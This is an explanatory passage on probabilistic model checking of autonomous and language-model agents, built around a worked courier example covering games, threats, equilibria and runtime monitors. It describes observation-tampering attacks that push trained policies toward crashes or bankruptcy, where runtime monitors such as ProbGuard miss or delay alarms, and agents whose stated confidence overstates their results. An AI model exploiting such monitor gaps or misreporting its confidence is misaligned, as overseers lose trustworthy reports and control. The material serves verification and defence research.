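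Without a time limit, finding the best policy for a POMDP is undecidable. Roughly, this is because a belief is a number with unlimited digits, and someone can design a POMDP whose actions change these digits the way a computer program changes its memory. A method that worked for every POMDP could then decide whether any given program ever stops, which is impossible. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) places POMDPs between ordinary MDPs and a still more general model, in which the probabilities of a POMDP are uncertain.

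An agent with a small, fixed memory is much easier to verify. If the courier remembers only whether the last signal was a warning, the program adds one bit to the true state and solves the usual equations for the resulting Markov chain. This gives the agent's exact success probability in the model, but it doesn't show how far the agent falls short of the best policy. The method rarely helps with a language model, because its memory is its whole transcript.

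Beliefs about other agents cause the same difficulty. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) extends temporal logic with beliefs, goals and intentions, so that one can specify that an agent must trust another with at least a certain probability. It distinguishes competence trust, a belief that the other agent is able to do something, from disposition trust, a belief that it is willing to. In its running example, Alice can keep her $10 or invest it with Bob, who then either shares the proceeds, leaving her with $20, or keeps everything. If Alice cares only about her own money, she should invest when she puts the probability that Bob will share above 0.5, just as the courier should enter the corridor when q is below 0.444.

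In this logic, beliefs can depend on everything that has happened so far, and Huang and colleagues prove that checking a formula is undecidable in general. They also identify restricted versions that an algorithm can check, some of them efficiently. A formula about trust describes only what Alice believes. To check whether her trust is justified, the verifier must also compute the actual probability that Bob will share.

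### Beliefs held as evidence and beliefs from a camera

Some agents store beliefs in a form that is easier to inspect. *Modelling and verifying BDI agents under uncertainty* (Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu, 2025) extends Can, the language for BDI agents described earlier, so that each belief has two whole numbers, one for the evidence for it and one for the evidence against. The agent holds the belief if the first number is larger. The paper's example is a submarine that inspects a pipeline. Its vision is less reliable far from the seabed, but seaweed is more likely to block its thrusters when it is close. PRISM again computes the probability that the mission succeeds.

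The two numbers can work like Bayes' rule, because multiplying odds is equivalent to adding their logarithms. For the courier, a prior of 0.2 counts as about 7 points against the rival being hostile. A warning adds 10 points in favour, and silence adds 8 points against. After a warning, the score is 10 to 7 in favour, so the courier believes that the rival is hostile.

With these weights, an agent holds a belief once the belief's probability exceeds 0.5, which may be the wrong point at which to change plans. The courier should switch at 0.444, which is close to that threshold. But if an interfering rival always destroyed the parcel, the courier should switch at q = 0.048, and waiting until it held the belief would be very risky. Designers therefore need to set the weights or the conditions on plans according to what is at stake.

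When the evidence comes from a camera and a neural network, nobody knows its error rates exactly. Suppose an engineer tests the warning system in 100 hostile and 100 calm cases, and it sounds in 80 and 10 of them. The 95% intervals are 0.708 to 0.873 for the hit rate h and 0.049 to 0.176 for the false alarm rate f. A courier that heeds the warnings succeeds with probability

0.9133 + 0.0111h − 0.0356f

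which is at least 0.915 for all values in these intervals. Heeding the warnings is therefore still better than ignoring them.

These intervals may not hold in another building with different lighting. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, address this in three steps:

1. Learn an interval MDP of the whole system, including the errors of its perception, from runs in the original environment.
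2. Use a model checker to bound the probability of unsafe behaviour in this model.
3. Collect runs in the new environment and compute the Bayesian probability that its true values lie inside the learned intervals.

The result is a nested claim, such as 90% confidence that the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 0.95. The test cases are a simulated agent that follows waypoints and a car that must climb a hill, using a camera to find its position. The method reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones.

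If the courier's warning sounds in 6 of 20 calm cases in a new building, then under a uniform prior the probability that the false alarm rate is still inside its interval is only about 6%, so the old guarantee provides almost no assurance there. If the true rate is 0.3, a warning raises q only to 0.4, and the courier should ignore it. The method measures whether the new environment resembles the old one, not whether it is safe, so a camera with far fewer false alarms would also get a low probability.

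### Finding where the agent switches

Counting deliveries is a very slow way to find out whether an agent uses warnings properly. Heeding them raises the courier's success probability by only about 0.005, so an engineer would need about 42,000 deliveries with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard test. Varying the evidence and watching the agent's choice is much faster.

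The engineer describes the situation to the courier several times, varying the prior from 0 to 1, and notes the prior at which the courier switches from the long route to the short one. The engineer does this once with a warning, once with silence and once without a sensor. If the courier's choices vary when the description stays the same, the engineer runs each description several times, and the switching point is the prior at which the courier picks the short route half the time. The table shows the prior at which different couriers would switch.

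| Evidence | Correct courier | Ignores the sensor | Trusts the sensor completely | Updates correctly, switches at q = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| warning | 0.091 | 0.444 | 0 | 0.030 |
| no sensor | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.200 |
| silence | 0.783 | 0.444 | 1 | 0.529 |

The distances between the three switching points show how the courier updates its belief, and their overall level shows how much risk it accepts. The courier in the last column weights every signal correctly but abandons the long route too early. An engineer who tested only a prior of 0.2, with a warning and with silence, couldn't tell the correct courier from one that trusts the sensor completely.

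Some further variations rule out simpler explanations for a correct result:

- If the short route succeeds with probability 0.85 instead of 0.889, the courier should switch at q = 0.833. A courier that has memorised 0.444 won't.
- If the prior is 0.01 and one warning arrives in three copies, q should rise only to 0.075. Three independent warnings would raise it to 0.838, so a courier that takes the short route has counted one warning three times.
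- Changing the rival's name or the colour of the warning light should change nothing.

Mistakes close to the switching point have little effect on the agent's chance of success. At q = 0.4, taking the wrong route lowers the success probability by only 0.004, so the engineer should weight each mistake by how much it lowers that probability.

### Whether the choice follows the stated belief

The switching test doesn't require the agent to state its belief, but if it does, the engineer can compare that belief directly with the agent's choices. Barkan and colleagues did this with contracts for Python tasks. A model earned $1 for a correct program, lost $1 for an incorrect one, and could decline any contract. It saw nine contracts one at a time, stated its chance of success on each, and learned the result of each one it accepted. It could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would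 earn nothing on average.

For every model, a cut-off in the stated probability predicted nearly all decisions. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decide approximately rationally given their estimates, but that the estimates are wrong. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, although it became no better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 barely changed and made almost no profit.

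The claim of rationality is weaker than it sounds. Barkan and colleagues derived a utility function u of the money earned so far, w, from the cut-off p at which a model is indifferent:

p × [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p) × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

Any cut-off between 0 and 1 gives a function that rises with money, so no cut-off can fail this part of the test. A model that accepts every contract follows a cut-off perfectly. The models also had to give the estimate and the decision in the same reply, which makes it easy for the two to agree.

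An agent's estimates can also be inaccurate even when they closely match its decisions. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents built models to forecast financial returns. In all 3,990 runs of commercial agents in the main experiments, the agent reported a positive finding exactly when it stated a probability of at least 50% that its model would beat a benchmark. When agents reported positive findings on one set of simulated data, their average stated probability was between 59% and 69%, but their models beat the benchmark only 35% to 48% of the time.

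### Checking the explanation

An agent that switches correctly might be calculating a probability, following a rule such as "a warning means a detour unless the rival is very unlikely", or recalling a similar exercise. Testing more cases eliminates more of the simple rules, but no finite set of choices can show how the agent decides. For example, a courier that estimates the odds of a hostile rival at twice the correct value, but also waits for twice the proper odds before it switches, makes the right choice every time because the two errors cancel out.

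An engineer might therefore ask the agent to explain itself, but the explanation also needs checking. Gross et al. break explanations into simple claims, such as which action is best, which of two states is safer, or whether a state is a dead end, from which the agent cannot reach the goal. They ask a language model about these claims and use Storm to compute the correct answers. In seven small environments, the average scores were 0.85 for Qwen3.5, 0.70 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.43 for Gemma 3 1B, compared with 0.51 for random answers. Finding dead ends and naming the worst action were the hardest tasks, which suggests that explanations of danger are less reliable than other explanations.

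The small model's ranking below random guessing is doubtful. One question is which of two states is more promising, and another is which is safer. In four of the seven environments, every score on these two questions is 0 or 1, so each probably had only one test case there. The averages still give these questions the same weight as questions with up to 20 cases.

The questions also concern the best possible behaviour in the environment rather than the reasons for a particular choice. A model that fails them can't be relied on to explain an agent's decisions, but even after passing, it may give a true statement that had no influence on its choice. Gross et al. acknowledge that a correct answer doesn't show that the wording reflects the model's own computation.

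An engineer can test an explanation further by changing the fact it cites. Suppose the courier takes the short route and gives the warning as its reason. With a prior of 0.2, it should take the long route once the engineer removes the warning. If it still takes the short route, the warning wasn't the reason. With a prior of 0.6, even a perfect courier would take the short route without any warning, so the explanation would be misleading even though the choice is correct.

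## Checking plans against an opponent who may interfere

The estimates in the last section treat the rival's behaviour as fixed but unknown. A real rival may watch the courier and decide at each step whether to interfere. The most cautious assumption is that it always makes the choice that hurts the courier most.

In the corridor, that choice is to interfere constantly, which lowers the long route's success probability to 0.833, as calculated earlier, and raises its damage probability to 0.167. On the short route, which the rival can't affect, the probabilities are 0.889 and 0.111, so the short route is now better. But neither route meets the requirement of at least 0.9 for success and at most 0.08 for damage.

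### Stochastic games and their value

A stochastic game is an MDP in which more than one player makes choices. In a turn-based game, only one player chooses in each state. The courier chooses at start, and the rival chooses in the corridor. The game is zero-sum if the players have exactly opposite aims.

The value of the courier's game is the highest success probability that the courier can guarantee whatever the rival does. In finite games of this kind, it is also the lowest success probability that the rival can hold the courier to, as Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022) note in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making*.

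Value iteration works as it does for MDPs, except that it takes a maximum in the courier's states and a minimum in the rival's:

V(s) ← max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) if the courier chooses in s

V(s) ← min_b Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, b) · V(s′) if the rival chooses in s

V stays at 1 for "delivered" and at 0 for "damaged". Each player's choices in the courier's game lead to these values:

| Round | Short route | Long route | V(start) | No interference | Interference | V(corridor) |
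| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.825 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.888 | 0.718 | 0.888 | 0.875 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| limit | 0.889 | 0.839 | 0.889 | 0.908 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

The value of the game is 0.889. (The limit for the long route is 0.839 instead of 0.833 because a courier that falls back to start can still switch to the short route.)

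PRISM-games, which extends PRISM to games, has a notation for such questions. The formula ⟨⟨courier⟩⟩ P≥0.9 [ ¬damaged U delivered ] means that the courier can choose its actions so that it succeeds with probability at least 0.9, whatever the other players do. Here the formula is false.

Once a trained policy fixes the agent's choices, the game becomes an ordinary MDP, and a model checker can find the worst case in polynomial time. Solving the full game is necessary only to find out whether another policy would do better. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for that, but Parker reports solving turn-based games with about six million states.

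Turn-based games can give the rival too much information. Suppose the building has two identical corridors, and the rival can block only one. If the rival sees which corridor the courier picks, it blocks that one, and the courier succeeds with probability 0.833. If both must choose at the same time, the courier can toss a coin and succeed with probability (0.933 + 0.833)/2 = 0.883. A courier that always picks the same corridor loses this advantage once the rival learns its habit.

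In a concurrent stochastic game, players move simultaneously. In Parker's example, two investors decide when to invest in a market that can bar them. He considers the turn-based version too pessimistic because it gives the market more information about the investors' actions than is realistic. Concurrent games take more computation because the program has to solve a small optimisation problem for every state in every round. Parker says the largest solved games have about three million states.

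### Occasional interference and uncertain numbers

The worst case may be too harsh for a rival who interferes only occasionally. If interference occurs independently at each corridor step with probability q, the courier damages the parcel with probability

(0.05 + 0.05q) / (0.75 − 0.15q)

This is at most 0.08 as long as q is at most 0.161. The success requirement holds up to q = 0.385. The long route remains better than the short one up to q = 0.5, but both fail the damage limit between 0.161 and 0.5.

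An engineer's estimate of q depends on whether they count visits or corridor steps. If the rival picks whole visits and interferes at every step of them, the damage limit allows interference on only 13.3% of visits, but these visits last longer and contain 16.1% of the corridor steps. In either case, the result holds only while the rival keeps behaving the same way.

The numbers in the interference row are also uncertain, since few companies have recorded many hostile encounters. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) combines an opponent with intervals for the transition probabilities. Suppose a step with interference damages the parcel with a probability between 0.08 and 0.12, and the courier stays in the corridor with probability 0.4. In the worst case, the probability of damage on the long route is 0.12/(1 − 0.4) = 0.2.

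In a zero-sum game, the rival has the same objective as "nature", the player that picks the worst values in the probability intervals. This lets He and Parker merge them into one player, so the game still has only two. In their experiments, the intervals at most doubled the computing time, and the program solved games with over two million states within two hours. Their method requires the probability of every transition that can occur to have a lower bound above zero.

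### Attackers who change what the agent sees

An attacker may also interfere with the courier's sensors rather than the corridor. The true state stays the same, but the policy receives a false description of it and may pick the wrong action.

Consider the courier with the warning sensor, which believes at first that the rival is hostile with probability 0.2. It takes the short route after a warning and the long route otherwise, and succeeds with probability 0.919. An attacker who controls the sensor can silence it when the rival is hostile and trigger it when the rival is away. The courier then always takes the worse route, and its success probability drops to

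0.8 × 0.889 + 0.2 × 0.833 ≈ 0.878

A courier that ignores the sensor succeeds with probability 0.913, with or without the attack. The sensor is therefore worth using only if attackers control it on fewer than about 13% of deliveries.

Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, measured this effect for trained neural networks. They assume that the attacker may change one number in the observation by at most ε. Their check has three steps:

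1. For every state, query the network with the true observation and with every false one that the attacker could produce.
2. Build an MDP that includes all the resulting actions as choices for the attacker.
3. Compute the largest probability of the bad outcome, and compare it with the probability without an attack.

The policy is robust if the two probabilities differ by no more than a chosen tolerance α. The table shows some of the results, with ε equal to 1 or 2.

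| Task | Bad outcome | Without attack | Worst attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| avoiding obstacles | collision within 100 steps | 0.1 | 0.87 |
| power grid | blackout within 100 steps | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| stock trading | bankruptcy | 0 | 0.81 |
| taxi | out of fuel with a passenger on board | 0 | 1 |
| taxi | drives on forever with a passenger on board | 0 | 0.44 |
| taxi | drives on forever without a passenger | 0 | 0 |

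The 0.1 and 0.2 are probably misprints for 0.01 and 0.02, because Gross and colleagues give the increases in these two rows as 0.86 and 0.95. If so, the attacks were even more effective than the table shows.

They also tried two specific attacks on the same policies. On the trading policy, one raised the probability of bankruptcy to 0.08 and the other had no effect, whereas the worst attack raises it to 0.81. An engineer who tested only these two would have thought the policy nearly safe.

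One attack gave the taxi a 0.19 probability of driving forever with a passenger on board. After 5,000 more training episodes under that attack, the attack no longer had any effect, but changing any other number in the observation now had the largest possible effect, an increase of 1. Engineers should repeat the whole check after retraining, instead of testing only the weakness they meant to fix.

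These results cover small policies trained by deep Q-learning, with whole-number observations and an attacker who changes only one of the numbers. For continuous observations, an engineer can use the interval methods described earlier. If the bounds on the network's output show that the network picks the same action for every observation within ε of the true one, an attacker limited to changes of that size can't change the action in that state. For agents that read text, a small change is much harder to define, because one added sentence can contain a new instruction.

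Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis, in *Adversarial Robustness of AI Agents Acting in Probabilistic Environments*, look for the smallest change an attacker can make to the environment's transition probabilities to break a requirement. For the courier's long route without interference, moving a probability of 0.01 from "delivered" to "damaged" in the corridor row raises the total damage from 0.067 to 0.08, and moving any more breaks the limit. The paper's own results are preliminary and cover only two time steps.

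### When a threat is credible

Suppose the rival announces, "If you enter the corridor, I will interfere." The announcement doesn't change a worst-case analysis, which already assumes interference. To judge whether the rival means it, the courier has to consider what the rival would gain by interfering once the courier is in the corridor.

Let a damaged parcel be worth 1 to the rival, and let each step of interference cost it k. If W is the rival's expected gain from the corridor onwards, then

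never interfering: W = 0.05 + 0.25W, so W = 0.067

always interfering: W = 0.10 − k + 0.40W, so W = (0.10 − k) / 0.6

The opponent benefits from interfering only if k is below 0.06. Of this threshold, 0.05 comes from the added risk of damage in the current step, and 0.01 comes from the courier's higher probability of staying in the corridor, where it may still damage the parcel later (0.15 × 0.067).

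A threat is credible if the rival would benefit from carrying it out when the time comes. The table shows the rival's expected gain for three values of k. If the courier stays out of the corridor, the rival's expected gain is 0.111, because the short route damages the parcel with that probability.

| Cost k | Always interferes | Never interferes | Courier stays out | The threat is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
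| 0.02 | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.111 | credible |
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.067 | 0.111 | credible |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.111 | a bluff |

At k = 0.10 the courier should take the long route, where it succeeds with probability 0.933 and meets both limits. At the two lower values of k it should take the short route.

If the courier already knows k, it learns nothing new from the announcement. Otherwise, the announcement is some evidence about k. A rival with k = 0.02 would prefer the courier to enter the corridor, so it has no reason to give a warning. A rival with k = 0.10 gains 0.044 if the courier believes the bluff. An announcement from a rational rival therefore suggests that k is above about 0.033, which makes the most dangerous rivals less likely.

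An announcement can also change the rival's payoffs, which Slantchev discusses as one way to make a threat credible. Suppose a rival with k = 0.10 has made its threat publicly and loses 0.06 in reputation for every step at which it lets the courier pass. Never interfering then gives it (0.05 − 0.06)/0.75 ≈ −0.013, which is worse than the 0 it gets from always interfering. The threat is now credible, so the courier should take the short route.

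### Checking equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own. This condition alone doesn't rule out empty threats. Suppose k = 0.10, the courier takes the short route, and the rival plans to interfere at every step if the courier enters the corridor. Switching to the corridor would lower the courier's probability of success from 0.889 to 0.833. The rival can't do better by changing its plan either, because the plan doesn't affect its payoff while the courier stays out of the corridor. The two strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the rival would never carry out its threat if the courier did enter.

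A subgame-perfect equilibrium must be an equilibrium from every state, including those the players never reach. In the corridor, a rival with k = 0.10 does better by not interfering, so this condition rules out the bluff. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for the courier to take the long route and the rival not to interfere.

Rational verification checks whether a system meets its requirement when the other agents pursue their own goals. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) argues that this is necessary for systems that combine conventional programs with autonomous robots or human users. The result can depend on the type of equilibrium. At k = 0.10, the courier's damage limit holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium but not in every Nash equilibrium, because the courier takes the short route in the Nash equilibrium with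 the bluff.

PRISM-games computes subgame-perfect equilibria. If there are several, it selects one by a criterion such as the highest total payoff for all players, so a requirement that holds in the selected equilibrium may fail in the others.

The result also depends heavily on the payoffs. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe three cars at an intersection, where two can proceed together if the third yields. A car gets 5 for crossing safely, −5 for yielding while another car crosses, and −100 or −1,000 for an accident, depending on who has the right of way. In the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, the second car yields. They then change only the second driver's payoff when all three cars proceed, from −1,000 to −4.5. This driver would now rather crash than yield, and in the new equilibrium the other two yield. A verifier who still assumed the original payoff would wrongly predict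 that the second car yields.

Equilibrium analysis can also show how to remove a bad incentive. Parker describes a protocol for local electricity networks in which households start their appliances at random times to avoid peaks in demand. An analysis with PRISM-games showed that households could gain by ignoring the protocol and that a simple penalty removed this incentive. The courier's owner could similarly install a camera in the corridor and fine anyone who interferes, which would raise k.

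### What equilibrium checking costs

The table compares the approximate sizes of the largest games that Parker reports solving with those that He and Parker report solving. The experiments had different settings, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

| Analysis | States with exact probabilities | States with intervals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| worst case, turn-based | 6 million | not tested |
| worst case, simultaneous moves | 3 million | over 2 million |
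| Nash equilibrium, simultaneous moves | 2 million | 0.4 million |

Intervals make equilibria much harder to compute. In one robot game with 20,450 states, adding intervals increased the time for a worst-case analysis from 16 to 32 seconds, and for an equilibrium analysis from 9 seconds to 48 minutes. According to He and Parker, nature can't join either player when the players' aims are not opposed, so it becomes a third player. The program must also list the possible equilibria in each state, which can take exponential time, and then discard those that fail for some values in the intervals.

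An equilibrium may not exist when a probability is known only to lie within an interval. If interference in a step damages the courier's parcel with a probability d between 0.08 and 0.12, the rival benefits from interfering when k is below d − 0.04. For a rival with k = 0.05, the threat is a bluff at d = 0.08 and credible at d = 0.12. No strategy is best for the rival at both values, so no equilibrium holds across the whole interval.

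### Games with neural networks

*Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) extends equilibrium checking to agents that perceive the world through neural networks. One test involves two aircraft that might collide. Each aircraft has nine networks that take as input the relative altitude, both climb rates and the time until the aircraft get too close horizontally. The networks issue advice such as "do not climb", and the pilot then chooses an acceleration.

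A zero-sum analysis assumes the worst case, in which the other pilot is trying to cause a collision. That assumption is wrong here unless someone has hijacked the other aircraft. The equilibrium analysis assumes that both pilots want to avoid a collision, and it yielded ways to reach a safe separation sooner.

The games in the published examples lasted only a few seconds. The usual method works backwards from the last step, choosing the best equilibrium in each state. Yan and colleagues show that this can lead to arbitrarily bad equilibria for the game as a whole, and propose an approximate method that improves the strategies step by step. These games also assume the players know the full state. According to *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022), no general algorithms exist for partial observation.

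### Worst cases or incentives

A worst-case bound holds whatever the rival wants, even if the rival is spiteful, confused or mistaken about what it stands to lose, as long as it has only the powers in the model. The bound also takes less computation.

But a courier that always plans for the worst case can cause more harm than one that doesn't. It takes the short route and damages 11.1% of its parcels, while the long route would damage only 6.7% if the rival is bluffing. It also gives up the corridor to anyone who could interfere, whether or not they would.

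Modelling the rival's incentives avoids this but requires knowing k. If the courier's owner assigns probability p to k being below 0.06, the expected damage on the long route is 0.067 + 0.1p, which meets the limit only if p is at most 0.133. The owner therefore has to be about 87% sure that the threat is a bluff. Even a rival with k = 0.10 may sometimes interfere by mistake. The long route still meets the limit if this happens at up to 16.1% of steps, so the argument from incentives doesn't require a perfectly rational rival.

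A safety guarantee should assume the worst case by default. If it relies on the rival's incentives instead, it should state that assumption, for example "damage at most 0.08, provided that the rival loses more than 0.06 per step by interfering". When choosing a route, the courier should use its best estimate of what the rival will do, because the short route isn't safe either.

### How much of this covers learned agents

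Researchers have applied these methods to only a few learned agents, most of them small. The attacks on observations involved small networks in simple simulated tasks. In the aircraft example, the networks only give advice, and the solver computes the pilots' decisions, so the analysis shows what rational pilots would do rather than how a trained policy behaves.

Hardly any work checks the plans of language model agents against an opponent. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, by Gross and colleagues, uses COOL-MC to check only models without one. Adding an opponent to such a small task would be straightforward, but it would be much harder if the opponent could send messages, since every possible message is a separate choice. Dantas and colleagues list scalability as an open problem even for agents without an opponent.

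In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) write that they know of no work connecting the model checking of strategies with negotiation between language model agents. Their program checks whether each message follows the rules of the negotiation, which is much easier than proving something about every possible strategy.

Their experiments also give a reason to be careful about predicting behavior from equilibria. They had two language models bid in an auction where bidding one's true valuation is always the best strategy. One model did so in all 30 trials. The other did so in only one trial, although its bids were usually close, and the item still went to the right bidder every time. An equilibrium analysis would have predicted the outcome correctly for both models, but it would have predicted the bids correctly for only one. In a game where small deviations matter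 more, the predicted outcome could be wrong too.

An engineer can at least give a language model courier the same kind of switching test for threats as for warnings. The prompt describes the two routes and the rival's payoffs and announcement. The engineer then raises k until the courier switches from the short route to the long one.

| Switches at | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| never, always short | gives in to every threat |
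| never, always long | ignores threats |
| k = 0.05 | counts only the additional damage in the current step |
| k = 0.06 | weighs the rival's choice correctly |
| k = 0.10 | forgets that damage can occur without interference |

Removing the announcement while still stating k should change nothing. If interference no longer made the courier stay longer (with probabilities of 0.65 for delivered, 0.10 for damaged and 0.25 for stay), the correct switching point would drop to 0.05, and a courier that had memorised 0.06 would switch at the wrong point.

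## Recomputing the risk while the agent acts

A check before departure gives the courier one success probability for the whole run, but this number soon goes out of date. A courier that finds the rival waiting in the corridor faces a higher risk than one that finds the corridor empty, even if both set out with the same odds. A runtime monitor therefore repeats the calculation while the agent acts:

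1. Map the current situation to a state of the model.
2. Compute the probability that the run stays safe from there.
3. If this probability is below a threshold, warn the agent or its owner, block the next action, or halt the run.
4. Otherwise, let the agent take its next step and start again.

Suppose the threshold is 0.9. Every run that enters the corridor ends in delivery or damage, so the probability of staying safe there equals the success probability. This probability is 0.933 if the rival stays away, so the monitor lets the courier continue, but it falls to 0.833 if the rival interferes constantly, and the monitor raises an alarm.

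Even a monitor with exactly correct probabilities can't predict chance outcomes. It raises no alarm in the calm corridor, although the courier damages 6.7% of its parcels there, each in a single step from a state that passed the check. In the hostile corridor it always raises an alarm, although 83.3% of the parcels would have arrived intact.

The courier may also be unable to see the rival. If it starts with a 0.2 probability that the rival is hostile, its probability of staying safe is 0.913 when it enters the corridor, 0.905 after one step of waiting and 0.894 after two. The alarm therefore comes after the second wait. Only 16% of hostile visits last that long, so the monitor misses the rest. It also raises an alarm on 6.25% of calm visits.

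The best threshold depends on what is at stake. Let a delivery be worth 1, a damaged parcel cost c, and a halted run be worth 0. With a probability p of staying safe, continuing is better than halting if p is greater than c × (1 − p), which means

p > c / (1 + c)

A threshold of 0.9 thus suits an owner for whom a damaged parcel is nine times as bad as a delivery is good. The formula assumes that halting does no harm, which is reasonable for a courier that can put the parcel down but not for a car on a motorway.

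### Following a BDI agent through its plans

Researchers have worked on checking agents while they run for at least ten years. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes a program that translates an agent into a PRISM model, with one variable for each belief and one for the progress of each plan. The translation takes tens of milliseconds on a laptop, and PRISM checks the model at design time and at run time.

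Listing all the states an agent can reach usually takes the most computation. Farrell, Ferrando and Xu (2025), in *Quantitative Operational Monitoring for BDI Agents*, propose doing it only once, before deployment, when a program builds a Markov chain of everything the agent might do. During operation, a monitor reads the agent's logs, matches the events to a path through the chain, and updates the chain to reflect the agent's progress. A model checker then computes the new probability of success. If the result is inconclusive, the agent continues and the monitor tries again with more data.

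Before Archibald and colleagues' packing robot starts, its best chance of storing both products is 0.6561. Once it has wrapped both in expensive bags, only the two moves remain, and the probability rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it used one cheap bag, the probability is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. An operator with a threshold of 0.7 would then get a warning before the robot moves either product, when there may still be time to change the bag.

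Farrell and colleagues expect the extra computation to be negligible, but their three-page abstract contains no measurements.

### Learning the chain from recorded runs

A modeller can work out a BDI agent's possible states from its plan library. A language model agent has no such library, so *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) learns a Markov chain from recorded runs. In one example, a household robot turns on the stove and then gets a request to fetch a package. It must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. No step breaks this rule until the ten minutes are up, so a monitor that checks only single actions would react too late.

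ProbGuard has four parts:

1. **Predicates.** An expert chooses yes-or-no conditions, such as "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed". Three conditions give at most eight abstract states. The expert also rules out impossible states and transitions, such as a car that reaches its destination after a collision.
2. **Learned chain.** A program converts the recorded runs into sequences of abstract states and counts the transitions. In the stove example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, which gives a probability of about 0.168.
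3. **PRISM query.** At each step, the monitor finds the current abstract state and uses PRISM to compute the probability that the run never reaches an unsafe state.
4. **Intervention.** If the probability is below the threshold, the monitor either halts the run or adds a warning to the agent's prompt. The warning names the safety rule, the current state and the transition that makes the situation risky. The language model still chooses the next action.

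A transition that is possible but missing from the records would get a probability of zero. To avoid this, the program can add 1 to the count of every possible transition. If three transitions are possible from the state with 184 observations, one that never occurred gets a probability of 1/187, or about 0.005.

The PRISM query took 430 milliseconds on average in the household tests. But the chain doesn't change during operation, so the program can compute the answer for each state in advance and store it in a table. Looking up the answer takes 5 to 8 milliseconds for small models and less than 50 for models with 32 states.

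Dantas and colleagues mention one other probabilistic monitor for language model agents, AgentGuard, which learns an MDP of the agent's behaviour during operation and checks requirements against it with probabilistic model checking. Because it learns during operation, AgentGuard can follow an agent whose behaviour changes, which ProbGuard can't do with its fixed chain. But its earliest estimates, which may be the most needed, rest on very little data.

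### Warning the agent or halting it

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, shows how many fewer tasks the agent completed at each setting for every unsafe run prevented.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Completions lost per unsafe run prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
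| none | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | – |
| halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 0.9 |
| halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 0.9 |
| halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 1.1 |
| halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 1.3 |
| warn in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 0.4 |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agent completed 47.74% of tasks, which is 80.4% of the baseline rate. (Dantas and colleagues mistakenly give 80.4% as the completion rate itself.) Halting at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed only about one task in ten.

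A monitor that halted runs at random would lose about 1.5 completed tasks (59.38/40.63) for every unsafe run it prevented. Halting at a threshold of 0.9 is only slightly better, so the monitor is poor at telling dangerous runs from harmless ones at that threshold. Warnings work much better because the agent can correct its plan and still finish the task.

It is less clear how much of this benefit comes from the probabilities, because Wang and colleagues do not report a control that reminds the agent of the same safety rule at every step. The computed probability also describes how the agent behaved in the recorded runs, without warnings. If a warning makes the robot turn back to the stove, its real chance of staying safe is higher than the computed one.

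### Early warnings and false alarms in driving

The second set of tests used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten rules and has no language model. Many traffic rules set a deadline, such as ten seconds to set off after a light turns green. ProbGuard tracks these deadlines by including a countdown in the state, as was done for the courier's two-step limit for the corridor.

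In all seven scenarios that ended in a violation, the monitor gave a warning beforehand. Wang and colleagues also ran it on safe drives to count false alarms.

| Threshold | Warning time before the violation | Safe drives with a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The monitor gave its longest warning, 38.66 seconds, at a threshold where it also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so that warning is not useful evidence that it can predict violations. The results at a threshold of 0.3 are more meaningful. Four of the seven warnings came more than six seconds ahead, but the other three came less than a second ahead. One check takes about 0.1 seconds, so a warning 0.01 seconds before a violation is useless.

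At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor also raises no alarm until the estimated probability of a violation reaches 70%. Few owners would accept that much risk of a collision. Lowering the threshold removed the false alarms, but better estimates might have removed some of them without delaying alarms so long.

### Why thirty runs were not enough for the guarantee

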